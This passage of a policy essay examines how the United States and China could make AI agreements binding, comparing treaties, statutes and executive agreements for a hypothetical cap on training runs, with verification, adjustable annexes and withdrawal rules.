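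The text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section contains no penalty, ban on spending or duty to report a change, and it does not mention China.

Its subject is also narrow. A president might launch nuclear weapons because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, and humans would still have made and carried out the decision. The same section welcomes the careful use of AI in early warning networks, so Congress evidently did not mean to keep AI out of everything that leads up to a launch.

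Even so, section 1638 makes the American position more credible than the Lima statement alone. Both houses passed it, Biden signed it, and a later administration that wanted to automate a launch would have to explain departing from a written policy. Congress could strengthen it by forbidding spending on any system that can launch a nuclear weapon without a human action. Officials would then need a new law to build one, and China could read the ban for itself.

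### An example: a cap on training runs

A promise about nuclear launch concerns only the government's own behaviour, but an agreement to limit the most powerful AI models would be harder to keep because private companies build most of them. A company creates a model in a training run, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations is a rough measure of the effort that went into the model.

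Suppose the United States and China agree to ban anyone in either country from carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, to declare their large data centres, and to admit each other's inspectors. The figure is invented, but the example helps show what each legal form would have to do.

The US negotiators would first have to decide whether the cap includes military projects. If it does, the agreement looks much more like a limit on armaments, so section 2573(b) may require a treaty or a new law. If they leave military projects out to make the agreement easier to approve, China will worry that the Pentagon is training larger models in secret, and the agreement could lose much of its value.

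| Legal form | Votes needed in Congress | Time to take effect | Force over American companies | How a president can leave | How to change the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators if all vote, then both houses for a law that binds companies | About ten months for New START, and longer if the law is late | Probably none until Congress passes that law | By notice, unless the Senate or Congress forbids it | New Senate vote, unless the treaty has a simpler procedure |
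| Statute after negotiation | A House majority and, in practice, 60 senators | About four months for SALT I | Whatever the statute provides | By notice, unless Congress forbids it | New statute, unless the first one delegates the power |
| Statute before negotiation, with limits | The same, but before there is a text | Soon after signature, plus any review period | Whatever the statute provides | By notice, unless Congress forbids it | The executive and China agree a change within the limits |
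| Sole executive agreement | None | Immediately | Only powers the president already has | By notice | The executive and China agree a change |
| Non-binding statement | None | Immediately | Only powers the president already has | At any time | A new statement |

Even after the Democrats' landslide in November 2026, a treaty will need votes from both parties in the Senate that meets in January. To reach 67 votes without Republican help, Democrats would have had to keep all 47 of their seats, including those of allied independents, and win 20 of the 22 Republican seats on the ballot. With the old total of 47, supporters would have needed 20 Republicans for a treaty and 13 to end debate on a statute. Each seat the Democrats gained lowers both numbers by one.

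Like Nixon, Trump may find it easier to win those votes than a Democratic president would, and some Democrats are already asking for a deal. But Trump would first have to want the cap. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, and the Commerce Department had tightened access to advanced chips days earlier, according to AsiaOne.

### How the five forms compare

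An Article II treaty would show the broadest support, but it would probably not be enough by itself. Congress would still have to make the cap binding on companies, set penalties and let inspectors into private buildings. Congress took 18 months to do this after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an AI treaty had the same delay, the United States could break its promise by failing to act while companies trained several generations of models.

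Since both houses would have to vote on that law anyway, it makes sense for Congress to approve the agreement in the same statute. Legislators would have read the text, so China would learn more from their votes than from a vote held before the talks. Congress could also guarantee a yes-or-no vote within a fixed number of days, as it did for trade deals in 1974. The Senate could then approve the agreement by a simple majority, although supporters would need 60 votes to pass the law creating that procedure.

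If Congress authorises an agreement before negotiations begin, the process starts more slowly but finishes faster. The Atomic Energy Act is a useful model. It lists conditions that an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation must meet, and the agreement can generally take effect after congressional review unless Congress passes a law against it. The United States has made two such agreements with China, in 1985 and 2015. A similar law for AI could require an agreement to include inspections, equal limits on both countries and an expiry date. The more precise these conditions are, the closer the vote on that law comes to approving the actual deal.

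A sole executive agreement would bind the United States internationally but give the president little new power over companies. The president could rely on existing laws instead, but rules made that way are fragile. In October 2023, Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A ban based on the same law would have been much more open to challenge in court than this reporting requirement.

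A non-binding statement has the same weakness at home and gives China no legal claim. The president could ask the companies to comply voluntarily. Some might agree, as they did in Paris, but a company that thought a competitor was exceeding the cap would have a strong reason to exceed it too.

The choice of legal form therefore matters most for how the agreement binds companies and least for how easily the United States can withdraw. A president can probably withdraw from an agreement in any of these forms without Congress's approval, unless Congress has forbidden it. Congress could write the law that binds companies so that it stays in force if the United States withdraws but lapses if China withdraws or breaks the agreement.

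### What China could offer in return

American senators would want to know how China was making its own promise believable. The most obvious counterpart to a vote in Congress is ratification by the Standing Committee of China's legislature. The two governments could ensure this by stating in the agreement that it requires ratification.

But the committee almost never refuses. If a sceptical senator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China means to comply, the committee's vote shouldn't change that estimate.

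Suppose China admits American inspectors to several data centres before Congress votes. The senator believes that a government planning to comply would do this 90 percent of the time and a government planning to cheat 30 percent of the time. Out of 100 governments, 36 that plan to comply would admit inspectors (90 percent of 40), as would 18 that plan to cheat (30 percent of 60). The chance that China plans to comply therefore rises to 36 out of 54, or 67 percent.

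Early inspections would make China's commitment more credible because China would expose some of its secrets without knowing whether Congress would approve the deal. They could also win votes in the Senate and so widen the range of agreements the United States could ratify. The United States would have to open some of its own sites in return, and American companies would probably object for the same reasons as Chinese ones.

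China should also write the cap into a published law with penalties, mainly so that companies and local officials follow it. Without such a law, a local government might protect a successful AI company that exceeded the cap.

During the Cold War, satellites helped each superpower check the other's missile launchers. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are training a forbidden model or running a search engine. An AI agreement would depend much more on access to buildings and records, so domestic law matters a great deal on both sides. In the United States, the State Department is already allowed to plan inspection systems for arms control, but it can put them into effect only "as authorized by law," according to GovInfo.

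### Fixed duties and adjustable numbers

A legislature can make a promise more durable by writing it into law, but AI changes quickly enough to make a detailed law obsolete. Suppose two governments write into law a cap of 10²⁷ operations per training run, and each year developers learn to get the same ability from a third of the computation. After two years, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. Developers could obey the cap while building models far more powerful than the negotiators had in mind. To keep the limit equally strict, the governments would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²⁶.

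Congress already faced this problem in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to write a framework for assessing AI models but did not set performance thresholds itself. Basumallik and colleagues find the omission understandable, because standards in a statute might soon be outdated and hard to change. Even so, the framework is not due until June 2027, a year and a half after the act passed.

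One answer is to separate the basic duties from the technical details. Congress would approve the duties to enforce a cap, declare data centres, admit inspectors and punish violations. An annex would set the level of the cap, the method of counting operations and the types of chip covered. The executive could then agree changes to the annex with China without asking Congress each time.

Older agreements work similarly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can add substances to its lists through a simplified procedure if nobody objects. They used it in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents, which Russian operatives had used in England the year before. The Montreal Protocol lets its members speed up cuts in the gases it already covers without new ratifications. New START let a joint commission adjust the treaty's technical rules if the changes did not affect substantive rights or duties.

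However, a tenfold change in an AI cap could decide which companies can compete, so Congress would give away much of its role if it left the number entirely to the executive. Congress could instead let the executive set any cap between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ and require a new vote to go outside that range. If computation became three times as effective every year, the executive could start with a cap of 10²⁷ and keep it equally strict by lowering it for a little over two years before reaching the lower bound.

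The upper bound would reassure China that an American president could not make the cap meaningless, and the lower bound would reassure American companies that they would not face a limit Congress had never considered. Clear bounds would also help in court. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members made after ratification were not law that American judges could enforce. The statute should therefore require an American agency to turn each change in the annex into a domestic rule by a deadline.

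Senators may also refuse to approve an agreement whose most important number can change, and China may doubt a cap that a future president can raise to the top of the range. A narrower range would reduce both concerns but require Congress to act again sooner. Still, a promise that legislators revisit every two or three years might be more credible than a permanent one that everyone expects to become irrelevant.

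Congress could include the statute in the annual defence act. That act passes every year, the 2026 version contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and Congress used an earlier version to restrict withdrawal from NATO. But a clause in such a large bill attracts less attention than a separate vote would. A senator can also support the whole bill while disliking the AI agreement, so the final vote would give China weaker evidence of support for the agreement than a separate vote would.

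### Joining and leaving

The rules on entry into force would determine whether an AI agreement includes the countries that matter. The Council of Europe's convention can take effect with five parties, none of which has to be the United States, and China has not signed it. This suits a treaty meant to spread common principles. A cap on training runs needs the countries that train the largest models, so it should take effect only when both the United States and China have ratified it, and others could join later. Requiring dozens of ratifications would be a mistake. The nuclear test ban treaty dates from 1996 and still has not taken effect, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first.

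A party can leave the Council of Europe's convention on roughly three months' notice, without giving a reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, as under the old missile treaties, declare that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must also help the other members confirm that it will be unable to build the forbidden systems.

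The last requirement is hard to believe, because the most likely reason for leaving is to build those systems. A country willing to prove it couldn't build them would have little reason to leave. The draft is right, though, that a short notice period would be dangerous.

Suppose it takes ten months to gather the chips, electricity and staff for a training run above the cap. A government that plans to leave the agreement can do this before it gives notice. With six months' notice, a surprised rival would still need four more months when the cap ended, whereas twelve months' notice would give it time to catch up. A year's notice would also be more likely to give the next president a say.

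A long notice period could keep a country bound while the other side cheats. The agreement should let a country suspend its duties quickly when inspectors find a serious violation, or when the other side refuses to let them in. The long notice period would apply to a government that had changed its mind. Congress could go further by forbidding the president to leave without its consent and by authorising either house to sue, an authorisation the NATO statute lacked.

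### The case for a quick informal deal

A statute with limits, annexes and inspections could take a year or more to negotiate and pass. By then the technology may have changed so much that governments would be regulating the wrong thing. An informal deal can take effect almost at once, as the parallel American and Soviet nuclear pledges did in 1991.

Nobody has much experience verifying limits on AI yet. The two governments could exchange information and try out inspections at a few sites before deciding what to make binding. If the methods fail, the governments can change them without returning to Congress. If the Senate votes too early, senators who reject a weak first draft may feel committed to opposing a better one. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and no president has asked it to vote on the treaty again.

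These are good arguments for promises that both governments want to keep anyway. Neither has an obvious interest in letting a computer start a nuclear war, so a simple statement about nuclear launch may be fairly reliable. A ban on autonomous weapons or large training runs is different because each side might gain by breaking it. The Islamabad Memorandum shows how little an informal text can constrain the parties once they stop wanting the same thing.

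An informal deal can also make a formal one harder to reach. Once the leaders have announced success, they have less reason to spend political capital on Congress, and companies will lobby to keep the rules voluntary. The governments could reduce this risk by setting the informal deal to expire after, say, one year and naming the parts they intend to put into law. If they didn't follow through, the failure would be public.

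Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could begin by writing down what they agreed in Shenzhen, including what counts as a major military action and what the human has to decide. They should also publish the text, because Congress might not otherwise see it under the reporting law's exemption for military instruments. Either leader could still easily abandon a written statement, but it would give Congress something specific to turn into law.
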